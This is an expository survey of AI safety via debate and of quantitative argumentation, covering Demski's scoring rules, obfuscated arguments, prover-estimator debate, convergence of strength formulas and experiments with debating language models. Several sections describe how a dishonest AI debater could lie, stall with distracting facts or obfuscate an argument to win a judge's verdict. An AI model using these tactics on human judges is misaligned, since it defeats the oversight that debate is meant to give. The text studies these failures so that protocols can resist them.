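Every debate about r ends without an imposed limit, and the proponent can win every one. If the opponent raises objection n, the full line of argument has 2n + 1 statements, and the proponent makes the last. But no limit set in advance is long enough for every debate. With a cap of 100 statements, the opponent can raise objection 50, which takes 101 statements to settle, so the debate stops one statement early with the opponent ahead.

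### Whether a losing debater should keep arguing

A debater who might get the last word has a reason to keep arguing even after running out of honest arguments. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski looked for rules that would make such a debater concede. His case for debate has three premises:

- Every bad argument has a defeater, which is an explanation of why it is bad. This also applies to bad defeaters.
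- The debaters are able to find these defeaters.
- If the judge only names a winner at the end, a losing debater gains by arguing on, even dishonestly.

The premise about bad arguments extends Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would violate people's values, someone could explain to them why. Demski considers this hypothesis neither clearly true nor clearly false, but asks what it would even mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could describe.

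To deal with the losing debater, Demski proposed that the judge score each statement as it is made, assuming nobody will refute it. A debater who seems to refute the previous argument decisively gains 1 point, and the other debater loses 2. Conceding, or saying something unconvincing, scores 0. The debate may end at random after each turn, and each debater's points are added up across turns.

In his example, a person asks how to spend $100. One AI suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the first AI has −2 and the second has +1. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second AI concedes. Both finish on −1, whereas both would have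 had 0 if the second AI had conceded at the start.

The size of the penalty matters because a dishonest reply goes unrefuted if the debate ends right after it. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability p, and the opponent refutes every dishonest reply if the debate continues. A dishonest reply gains 1 point immediately and incurs the penalty with probability 1 − p. If the penalty were 1 point, the expected gain would be 1 − (1 − p) = p, so lying would always beat conceding. With a penalty of 2 points, the expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half. If one turn in ten ends the debate, a dishonest reply gains 0.1 points on average under the smaller penalty and loses 0.8 under the larger one.

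Vojtěch Kovařík, another debate researcher, argued that one side's gain should always equal the other's loss. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if confusion means a draw, but may do better to keep quiet if it means that both sides lose. Demski accepted that this worry applies to his own rules if the debaters aren't already honest.

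Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, raised a similar problem in the comments on the post. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie. The second would gain 1 point for refuting it truthfully, but would then lose 2 if the liar found another convincing lie. If the chance of that is above one half, the second debater should concede and leave the lie unanswered. The penalty therefore discourages honest replies as well as dishonest ones. Demski agreed that this was a serious defect.

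Shah's more general objection applies when every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge. He argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can then make honesty the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither debater would gain by switching alone. The scores don't help the debaters distinguish true statements from false ones, so for any honest strategy, some partly dishonest strategy scores just as well. He suspected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or the two would keep refuting each other until one got the last word.

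The endless chain has the same symmetry. Removing a₀ and renumbering the rest gives the same graph with the two sides swapped. Any rule that depends only on the attacks must treat both sides alike, apart from who spoke first or last.

Demski later added a note to the post conceding that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring rule. He wrote that if a dishonest debater can argue forever, there are bigger problems, because a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Shah thought one must assume that convincing dishonest replies sometimes don't exist, while Demski still preferred to assume only that they are harder to find during training than honest ones. Training might then make the debaters honest before they learn to lie well, even though perfect players would have no reason to be honest. Demski's assumption is weaker and probably more realistic, but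 it becomes less reassuring as the debaters improve and find more of the convincing dishonest replies.

Honesty wins under ordinary win-or-lose scoring if two conditions hold. Every dishonest argument must have an honest refutation that the debaters can find, and every line of argument must reach, within the permitted length, an honest argument that has no convincing reply. The honest debater then always makes the last convincing argument, and Shah concluded that honesty is the only equilibrium. If most lines reach such an argument in time but a few do not, honesty is usually the better strategy, but a dishonest one can sometimes do equally well.

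A debater can also avoid losing by ignoring the other side's argument. Demski gave the example of a debater who shows that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking the sum into three easy ones. The opponent claims that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which step of the honest argument is wrong, the opponent says that one must be, but that finding it would take too long. If the honest debater instead attacks 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent defends it with 2 + 4 = 7, and can continue this way without end. To prevent this, the rules have to make each debater dispute a particular part of the other's case.

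### Ending on a claim the judge can check

Recursive debate has a rule for ending the exchange. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the debater breaks that one down. This continues until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check directly. The last statement has no reply because the judge has settled it. The number of rounds depends on how many times the original claim needs breaking down.

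Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are up to a billion. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he disputes, and Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. After 30 rounds the range contains a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two counts must be wrong in every round, so Bob can always pick a false one. If her total is right, she can answer truthfully throughout and Bob cannot win.

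Irving and colleagues use counting primes as one example of what debate can do in principle. A judge alone can answer the questions in P. With one statement from a debater to check, the judge can answer those in NP, and each further statement allows questions with one more "for every" or "there is". They prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. Such a debate can follow a computation far too long to run. If the judge can check one step, 100 rounds of halving are enough to find an error among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) steps. Buhl and colleagues note that adding cross-examination of a debater extends the method to NEXP, an even larger class whose "yes" answers may have exponentially long witnesses.

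Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the limit on the debate's length suits the question. In a real debate, the limit is likely to reflect the judge's patience instead.

### Debates that stop too early

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who hears only a limited number of facts. The world consists of a list of facts, and the debaters know all of them. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing N facts each. They cannot lie about the facts. The judge updates correctly on each one but ignores the possibility that the debaters chose them selectively. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

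If the correct answer depends on at most N facts, it wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With even one more relevant fact, this is no longer guaranteed. The winning answer can then be as wrong as possible, and for some questions the average error is one half. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this happens.

Some questions are unfair to one side. If a patch is safe only when it passes 50 separate checks, the debater who defends it has to report all 50, while the opponent only has to avoid helping.

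In other debates the outcome is uncertain until the end. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of switches are on. All of them are on, but the judge believes that almost all are off. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is on, the judge is confident that it was the last one and changes sides. As in the endless chain, the judge sides with whoever spoke most recently, although here the number of relevant facts is finite.

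A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that makes the judge's estimate drop sharply. An equally unlikely fact restores the estimate, but the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal it. If it takes several facts to restore the estimate, one distraction uses up several turns. Enough distractions keep the honest debater from ever getting to the main case.

These failures suggest testing whether the result changes when the debaters swap speaking order. Suppose that, in the model, the judge would end at 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other. Every answer between these two is then optimal for the debaters, and at least one of those answers is off by 0.2 or more, wherever the truth lies. Kovařík and Carey conclude that a debate whose payoffs depend heavily on speaking order is probably far from tracking the truth. In the endless chain, changing who speaks last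 reverses the verdict completely.

Some debates can stop early without changing the result. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, their order does not matter, and each debater should reveal the strongest ones available. If both debaters present their evidence from strongest to weakest, none of the remaining facts on the side that is behind can be stronger than its latest one. The judge can stop once that side would still lose even if it revealed an equally strong fact in every remaining turn. Facts that neither side would have had time to reveal in the full debate could still overturn the result.

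### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even a debate with enough rounds can go wrong if the honest debater does not know which claim to dispute. Suppose that x is the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can quickly show that x is not prime with the Miller–Rabin test, but the test does not reveal the factors. He therefore knows that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor x, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

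If Bob picks the wrong range, Alice's claim about it is true and he loses. If he guesses right, she divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. Alice can do this even though she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

This is an obfuscated argument. The example comes from Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020 after it had come up in experiments with human debaters. Every line of argument ends in a claim that a particular number does not divide x, which the judge can check instantly. A decisive rebuttal also exists, so Demski's premise that bad arguments have defeaters holds, but the premise that the debaters can find these defeaters fails.

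Bob could easily win by running the Miller–Rabin test in front of the judge, but the rule that stops a dishonest debater from evading the proof that 2 + 2 = 4 also stops Bob from changing the subject. A debater who says "There is a mistake in there, but I can't tell you where" may be evading the argument or telling the truth, and a judge who cannot follow the whole argument can't easily tell which.

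One earlier solution was to give up recursion and have the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The judge would then lose the main advantage of debate, which is having to look at only a small part of the argument.

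### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the recursion but no longer require Bob to locate the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks claims down as before. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely the claims are to be true. A simplified version of the protocol goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks a "yes" answer is.
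2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob states how probable each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. If Bob's new numbers imply a different probability for the current claim, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the change and loses points if she predicted the opposite.
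5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates in step 4. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob in an error can make up for her earlier losses.

In the debate about x, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. He thereby declares Alice's main claim false while giving each of her subclaims a 90% chance of being true. To score, Alice has to pick a range for which 90% is badly wrong, but only the false subclaim qualifies, and she can't find it either. For any other range the right figure is 100%, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points, or by at most one percentage point if she obfuscates again in the next round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice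 uses, Bob has one that needs only moderately more computation and produces probabilities she cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

This protection also lets Bob be slightly doubtful about every part of a correct argument, and if the argument needs all its parts, these small doubts may add up to a rejection. An honest Alice is therefore sure to do well only if her breakdown is stable. Take a claim with q subclaims whose correct answers are z₁, …, z_q, and suppose that random errors make each answer wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may depend on each other in any way. The breakdown is ρ-stable at this claim if, for every ε above zero and every such pattern of errors, the verdict on the claim changes with probability at most ρε. The theorem requires this at every claim that the debate might reach when Alice plays her honest strategy.

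Suppose a claim needs all ten of its subclaims. If exactly one is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one, then ε is 1/10 and the verdict is certain to change, so ρ is 10. No breakdown into ten parts can have a higher ρ, because the chance that any part is wrong is at most 10ε. When the verdict depends on a majority, ρ can be much lower. In the earlier example of 99 papers, if two thirds support the claim, reversing the majority takes errors in about a quarter of the supporting papers. If the errors are spread evenly over those papers, ε is about 1/4 and ρ is about 4. With a bare majority of 50, one error is enough, so ρ is 50.

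The first version of the paper stated the condition in terms of conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected the definition, which now limits the overall probability that each answer is wrong.

This kind of stability differs from the stability of a verdict under new arguments, and a claim can have either without the other. Suppose that 90 of 100 tests of the patch succeed, and that the patch counts as safe if most of them do. A few misread results would not change the verdict, so the breakdown is very stable. But argument B, that the tests do not cover concurrent writes, overturns the verdict without changing any of the results. A correct mathematical proof, by contrast, may need every step, which makes ρ as large as possible, yet no new argument can overturn it.

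The main theorem compares the average payoffs of honest and dishonest provers in a debate that breaks claims down over d rounds. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her breakdown is ρ-stable, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can limit her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. A prover who is right 70% of the time can therefore earn only about 70% of what an honest one can. The limit on dishonest provers holds even for unstable breakdowns, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Buhl and colleagues explain that the protocol returns no answer when the stability condition fails.

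Stability also affects how quickly training can work. If Bob had to guess which of eight subclaims was false in each of five rounds, he would find the flaw about once in 8⁵ = 32,768 debates. With ρ = 2, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after about 2⁵ = 32 debates. But the proven bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims, and this is about a billion for ten subclaims. The guarantee is therefore practical only when each claim has a few subclaims. It also applies to averages over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong answer to a particular one.

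Many correct arguments have no known stable breakdown. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical claims to a proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. They also note that their protocol lacks the original proposal's back-and-forth of argument and counterargument. Bob can doubt Alice's subclaims, but he cannot introduce new considerations. If her breakdown of "the patch is safe" covers only the test results, Bob has no move that corresponds to B. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that correct answers to the subclaims always give the correct answer to the claim, which is much easier to guarantee for a computation than for a judgement that a patch is safe.

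## Convergence when arguments have numerical strengths

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives each claim a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. Many argumentation systems similarly give every argument a strength between 0 (total rejection) and 1 (total acceptance), so a weak objection does less damage than a strong one. Under the labelling rules, a single unanswered objection defeats its target, however weak the objection is. Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, note that such labels may be too coarse for online debates.

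### Starting strengths and update formulas

A quantitative graph consists of a set of arguments, a starting strength for each, and two relations, attack and support. The starting strength measures how convincing an argument is before anyone considers the others. It may come from a source's reputation, votes, or a language model's estimate. A formula then turns starting strengths into final ones.

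One widely used formula is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, introduced it for software that helps people weigh up difficult decisions. As *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) writes it out, the calculation for an argument with starting strength τ goes like this:

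1. Combine the attackers. If their strengths are x₁, …, xₖ, the attacking force v⁻ is 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ), or 0 if there are none.
2. Combine the supporters in the same way to get the supporting force v⁺.
3. If v⁻ is at least v⁺, the final strength is τ(1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)). Otherwise it is τ + (1 − τ)(v⁺ − v⁻).

Two attackers of strength 0.5 have a combined force of 0.75, so they reduce an argument from 0.8 to 0.2. Adding a supporter of strength 0.5 cuts the net force to 0.25, so the argument ends at 0.6.

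The weighted h-categoriser handles only attacks. It divides an argument's base score τ by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' strengths. The quadratic energy model subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' total to get s, and computes E = s²/(1 + s²). The final strength is τ(1 − E) if s is negative or zero, and τ + (1 − τ)E if s is positive.

These formulas can give quite different results. In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) consider an argument that starts at 0.5, with an attacker of strength 0.9 and supporters of strengths 0.1 and 0.2. It ends at 0.19 under DF-QuAD and 0.37 under quadratic energy. They criticise DF-QuAD because an attacker and a supporter of strength 1 cancel out, however many other arguments there are on either side. They also criticise quadratic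 energy because it depends only on the difference between the totals, so 102 full-strength attackers against 100 full-strength supporters lower the argument's strength as much as two full-strength attackers with no supporters.

### Partial restoration

If every argument in the patch debate starts at 1, DF-QuAD agrees with the labels. C keeps its strength of 1, B falls to 0, and A returns to 1. If they all start at 0.8, A recovers only partly:

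| Arguments stated so far | A under DF-QuAD | A under quadratic energy | A under the h-categoriser |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, B | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| A, B, C | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

C restores 80% of the strength A lost to B under DF-QuAD, 51% under quadratic energy and 31% under the h-categoriser. In the first experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, people's ratings of A recovered a little under two thirds of what they had lost. But there is no fixed way to convert those ratings into these strengths, so the comparison cannot show which formula describes people best.

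Numerical strengths can also reduce the advantage of having the last word. If every argument starts with a strength of 1, the h-categoriser gives the opening argument strengths of 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8 and so on as the chain of rebuttals grows. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues recall that these values alternate around a limit, which is about 0.618. The tenth argument changes the opening argument's strength by only 0.0002. Under DF-QuAD with starting strengths of 0.8, each new rebuttal has 80% of the effect of the one before. With starting strengths of 1, the effect never shrinks, and every rebuttal reverses the result, as it does with labels.

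### Two arguments that attack each other

Suppose again that C and D attack each other because the version numbers in the analyser's report and the server's log differ. Each argument's final strength depends on the other's, so the usual method begins with the starting strengths and repeatedly updates both arguments at once. Under DF-QuAD, C's new strength is τ(1 − D's old strength), and D's new strength is τ(1 − C's old strength).

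| Round | C and D, starting at 1 | C and D, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0.3125, 0.3125 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0.34375, 0.34375 |

With starting strengths of 1, the two values alternate between (1, 1) and (0, 0) forever. With starting strengths of 0.5, both converge to 1/3, the solution of x = 0.5(1 − x).

The two cases differ in how much each update scales a change. If D's strength rises by some amount, C's next value falls by τ times that amount. When τ is 0.5, each round halves the distance to the equilibrium value of 1/3, from 1/6 to 1/12 to 1/24. When τ is 1, the distance to equilibrium never shrinks.

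The equations have solutions even though the values swing. With starting strengths of 1, any two strengths that add up to 1 satisfy them. The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) match the two preferred extensions, and (0.5, 0.5) resembles leaving both arguments undecided. Simultaneous updates from (1, 1) never reach a solution.

*Graduality in Argumentation* (2011) describes how to replace a cycle with infinite graphs that have no cycles. The dispute between C and D becomes an endless chain in which a copy of D attacks C, a copy of C attacks that copy of D, and so on. Each round of updating has the same effect as adding one more argument to the chain, so the swing between 1 and 0 is another form of the last-word problem.

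Unequal starting strengths can settle a dispute that labels leave undecided. If C (the report) starts at 0.9 and D (the log) at 0.6, C converges to 0.78 and D to 0.13. If A and B both start at 0.8, A converges to 0.66.

### Which calculations converge

On a graph without cycles, the calculation always converges. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, prove this for all well-behaved formulas that first combine an argument's attackers and supporters and then adjust its starting strength. Arguments without attackers or supporters never change, and any other argument is fixed once the number of rounds equals the length of the longest path leading to it. A program can instead compute each argument once, after everything it depends on. If debaters may attack or support only earlier statements, the graph has no cycles,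 so every argument in the transcript has a definite strength.

*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) bounds how much one update can magnify a change in strengths in a graph with cycles. Under DF-QuAD, the bound for an argument is its number of attackers and supporters times the larger of its starting strength τ and 1 − τ. Let λ be the largest bound in the graph. If λ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution, the updates converge to it from any starting point, and the error after k rounds is at most λᵏ. For C and D with starting strengths of 0.5, λ is 0.5, so ten rounds bring the error below 0.001.

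An argument with two attackers always has a bound of at least 1, because τ and 1 − τ cannot both be below one half. For DF-QuAD, the guarantee therefore covers only graphs in which each argument has at most one attacker or supporter. Mossakowski and Neuhaus and Potyka give these limits and counterexamples:

| Formula | Always converges if no argument has more attackers and supporters than | Can fail with |
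|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD, starting strengths strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Quadratic energy | 1 | 2 |
| Euler-based | 4 | 6 |
| Max Euler-based | no limit | no failures |
| Weighted h-categoriser, attacks only | no limit | no failures |

The Euler-based formula adds up strengths the same way quadratic energy does, but adjusts the starting strength differently. Its "max" version uses only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter.

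In Potyka's counterexample for DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, one argument starts at 0.9 and another at 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Strengths can also fail to converge without self-attacks. Suppose each side of a debate has three arguments, all starting at 0.8, and each argument attacks all three on the other side. Under DF-QuAD, all six strengths end up swinging between about 0.78 and 0.01. Under quadratic energy, they swing between about 0.62 and 0.18, while under the h-categoriser they converge to 0.38.

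Mossakowski and Neuhaus prove that any well-behaved formula that handles both attacks and supports by summing the strengths of attackers and supporters fails to converge on some graphs. When an argument has enough of either, even small differences in their strengths add up to a large one, and the next update overshoots.

Failures to converge seem to be uncommon on random graphs. Alfano and colleagues propose new formulas that divide the net influence on an argument by a measure of the total attack and support it receives. The resulting strengths can also oscillate forever, but they converged on at least 95% of 3,000 random graphs with between 100 and 3,000 arguments. Random graphs may be a poor guide to debates, where both sides have a reason to attack the same few points repeatedly.

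### Guaranteed convergence and its cost

Reducing the influence of attackers and supporters can make a formula converge, but Potyka shows that final strengths then stay close to the starting ones. The max Euler-based formula converges on every graph, and under it no strength can move more than 0.25 from its starting value. An argument that starts at 0.9 therefore stays above one half even after a decisive rebuttal. In one of Potyka's comparisons, where every argument starts at 0.9, the target ends at 0.862 under this formula whether it has one attacker or 100. Under quadratic energy, it falls to 0.498 with one attacker and to 0.001 with 100.

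Potyka's other remedy is to keep the formula and take smaller steps. Each strength moves only part of the way to its new value before the next calculation. When C and D have starting strengths of 1, moving half of the way takes both to 0.5, where they stay. In Potyka's own example, strengths under DF-QuAD still swing endlessly when they move 90% or 80% of the way, but not when they move half of the way.

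As the steps become infinitely small, the method becomes a differential equation in which each strength changes at a rate equal to the formula's value minus the strength's current value. If the strengths settle, they solve the original equations, and on graphs without cycles they are the same as before. When Potyka was writing, there was no strong general guarantee that the strengths would settle, though nobody had found a graph on which they failed to.

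### When the dialogue grows

Convergence on a fixed graph does not make a verdict stable, because adding an argument can change the result. In the patch debate, the calculation for A, B and C finishes after two rounds of updating, with A's strength at about 0.67 under DF-QuAD. Adding D then lowers A's strength to 0.26.

Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues prove that, in a tree of attacks scored with the h-categoriser, adding attackers to an argument that counts against A raises A's strength, and adding them to one that defends A lowers it. The size of the change depends on the rest of the tree.

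Two agents can also give a claim the same strength for different reasons. In one example, the first agent knows two attacks on a claim and an answer to each, while the second knows only one of the attacks and no answers. Both give the claim a strength of 0.5. If the second agent learns the answer to that attack, the strength it gives the claim rises to two thirds, so learning something the first agent already knew makes them disagree.

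They also simulated debates among seven agents, each of whom knew part of a tree of 20 arguments. The more likely agents were to learn from one another, the closer the claim's final strength came to its strength in their pooled graph. The correlation between the probability of learning and the distance between these two strengths was −0.55. When agents could also vote on arguments, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

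### Safety, liveness and fairness

Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, define several properties of a growing dialogue, with names borrowed from the study of computer programs. They represent the dialogue as a sequence of graphs and choose a threshold of credibility, along with some topic arguments that appear in every graph. They then define:

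- **Safety:** every topic argument reaches the threshold in every graph.
- **Liveness:** every topic argument reaches the threshold in the last graph.
- **Oscillation:** every topic argument crosses the threshold at least once.
- **Ideal fairness:** if one topic argument is safe, all of them are.
- **Live fairness:** if one topic argument is live, all of them are.
- **Cautious fairness:** if one topic argument is safe, all of them are live.

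Suppose A is the only topic argument and the threshold is 0.5. Its successive strengths under DF-QuAD are 0.80, 0.16, 0.67 and 0.26, so it crosses the threshold three times and is neither safe nor live. If the dialogue stops after C, A is live but still not safe. Under quadratic energy, A is live even after D, with a strength of 0.56.

As an example of fairness, suppose A and B are the topic arguments and the starting graph contains only those two. B's strengths are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.67, and A's are 0.16, 0.67 and 0.26. The dialogue is ideally fair and cautiously fair, but only vacuously, because neither argument is safe. Live fairness fails because B ends above the threshold and A does not.

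Ganguly and colleagues also measure degrees of fairness by counting how often each argument reaches the threshold. Here A reaches it once and B twice. Their measure based on the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, gives about 0.24, where 0 means perfect equality. Their measure based on entropy gives about 0.92, where 1 means perfect equality.

Such equality may be a reasonable aim when the topic arguments are proposals from different people that could all be good. It is a poor aim for rival claims, at most one of which can be true, because a debate that shows B is false should leave the two unequal.

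Safe arguments are always live and never oscillate. Ganguly and colleagues prove that safety and liveness coincide if no new argument attacks or supports an old one, because the strengths of the old arguments then never change. Both ideal and live fairness imply cautious fairness. These results follow quickly from the definitions, but stronger guarantees are hard to find. In one of their graphs, steadily strengthening a single argument first raises the strength of a topic argument and then lowers it, so checking only the weakest and strongest cases would miss what happens in between.

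An argument can be safe without having a stable verdict, because safety covers only the graphs that occurred. Liveness covers only the last of these graphs. The definitions are more useful for examining a finished debate than for deciding whether to continue one. In a finished debate, repeated crossings indicate that a claim was in serious dispute.

### Small changes near a threshold

A judge who has to approve or reject the patch needs a cut-off, and near the cut-off a small difference in strength can reverse the verdict. The debate method in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* counts a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5. Under quadratic energy, A has a strength of 0.49 after B's rebuttal and fails. If B had started at 0.75 instead of 0.8, A would have had 0.51 and passed. The starting strengths are often rough estimates, so a difference of 0.05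 may be estimation error.

One reply is that a judge can tell from a strength, but not from a label, how close the decision was. After C, A's strength under DF-QuAD is 0.67. Even if all three starting strengths were off by 0.1 in the directions worst for A, it would be 0.7 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.3), or 0.51, and A would still pass. More generally, when Potyka's λ is below 1, errors of up to ε in the starting strengths change no final strength under DF-QuAD by more than ε/(1 − λ), so such errors can't overturn a verdict with a larger margin than that.

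When λ is above 1, a tiny error in the starting strengths can matter even far from the threshold. In the debate with three arguments on each side, updating in infinitely small steps brings all six strengths to about 0.29. If the three arguments on one side start at 0.81 instead of 0.80, that side ends at about 0.79 and the other at about 0.01.

A judge could also leave a claim undecided when its strength is close to the threshold, say between 0.4 and 0.6. A small change in strength near 0.4 or 0.6 could still change the verdict, but only to or from undecided.

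Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, test how much a result depends on each argument. Their system builds a tree of attacks and supports for each candidate answer, cuts the link from one argument at a time, and recalculates the strengths to see whether a different answer wins. In the patch debate, cutting the link from C lowers A's strength from 0.67 to 0.16, so the verdict depends entirely on the analyser. If the proponent had also offered the stress test as an answer to B, with a starting strength of 0.8, A's strength would have been 0.77, and cutting the link from C would have lowered it only to 0.67. This test can identify arguments that deserve a closer check, but it can't show that D is missing.

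## Experiments with debating language models

The theorems so far assume that the attack graph is correct and that the verdict follows from it. Debates between language models can violate both assumptions. A model may misjudge which statements attack which, and a judge may favour an answer because most debaters gave it or because one side sounded more expert.

### Systems that compute the verdict

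In some recent systems, language models write the arguments and a formula determines the outcome. ArgLLM, which Gabriel Freedman and colleagues published in 2025, prompts a model to write arguments that support or attack a claim and to estimate each one's strength. A formula then uses these estimates to calculate a final value for the claim.

In November 2026, *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* compared ArgLLM with simpler methods on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about human debates, drawn from six collections. The questions included whether a reply in an online forum changed the original poster's mind, which side of a public debate gained more support from the audience, and whether the petitioner won a case at the US Supreme Court. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the arguments.

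| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, one layer of arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek answers directly | 74.4% |
| Majority of five DeepSeek answers | 76.4% |
| Perplexity Decider answers directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.4% |

ArgLLM did worse than asking the model directly. Qnt-Arg, the study's own method, did best. It writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the transcript and takes the claim's starting strength from Perplexity Decider, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. Much of its advantage comes from that starting strength. When every claim started at 0.5, accuracy fell to 74.8%, about what DeepSeek achieves by answering directly. The arguments helped most when the starting estimate was close to even. When confidence in the starting estimate was at least 80%, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced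 33.

The formula made better use of the arguments than a language model did. When DeepSeek received the same graph, with all the strengths and the starting estimate, and made the decision itself, it was right 75.1% of the time.

Most of these questions are about who persuaded an audience, a forum user or a court, which is not the same as who was right. A method that accurately predicted people's biases would score well on them.

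The study's other method, Qlt-Arg, uses an attack graph and grounded semantics to check factual claims against passages from the web, treating each passage as an argument. DeepSeek picks out the pairs that contradict each other, a scoring model called Jev rates each passage's credibility, and the more credible passage in a pair attacks the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but according to the article under it, vomiting had torn the oesophagus. The article scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article attacked the headline. DeepSeek answered "yes" from the passages alone, but "no" when it was also given the credibility scores and a list of the accepted passages.

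A passage can attack only a less credible passage, so the attacks cannot form a cycle and every passage is either accepted or rejected. The method cannot label a real stand-off undecided. If two contradictory passages are equally credible, neither attacks the other, and the grounded extension can contain both.

The graph often rejected no passages. With up to ten passages per question, the grounded extension contained all of them for 73% of questions in CONFACT, a dataset about conflicting sources, and for 82% and 94% in two other datasets. On CONFACT, the labels and credibility scores together raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. The scores alone gave 78.5%, and the labels alone lowered it to 76.7%. On one of the other datasets, using the method for every question reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 81.0%. The researchers then limited the method to questions where the graph rejected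 at least one passage, and it beat plain retrieval in all six tests, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. They chose this limit after analysing results on the same datasets, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

ARGORA, the system by Jin and colleagues that cuts links to see which arguments matter, combines a graph of arguments with a separate judgment from a coordinating model. Several copies of a model each propose an answer, then argue about all the answers. The system drops arguments that are too similar to earlier ones, since repetition would inflate the strengths. The coordinating model then reads a summary of the discussion, without seeing the graph, and rates the answers itself. If its top-rated answer differs from the graph's and its confidence is high enough, ARGORA looks for a single link whose removal would make the graph support that answer. ARGORA may then change its answer,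 so the final answer is not always the one the full graph supports. Jin and colleagues report competitive accuracy on a range of benchmarks. When the copies disagreed at first, the system corrected more errors than it introduced.

### A graph in which everyone attacks everyone

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Rashomon Memory*, let the attacks form cycles. Their system is a memory for an AI agent that advises a business. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 look after client relationships, risk and finance, and each keeps its own record of the same events. When a user asks a question, each copy proposes an answer and may attack the others' answers as misleading for that question. The system then computes the grounded extension. Sadowski and Chudziak tried four questions about a client who had received a 15% discount:

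| Question | Attacks | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
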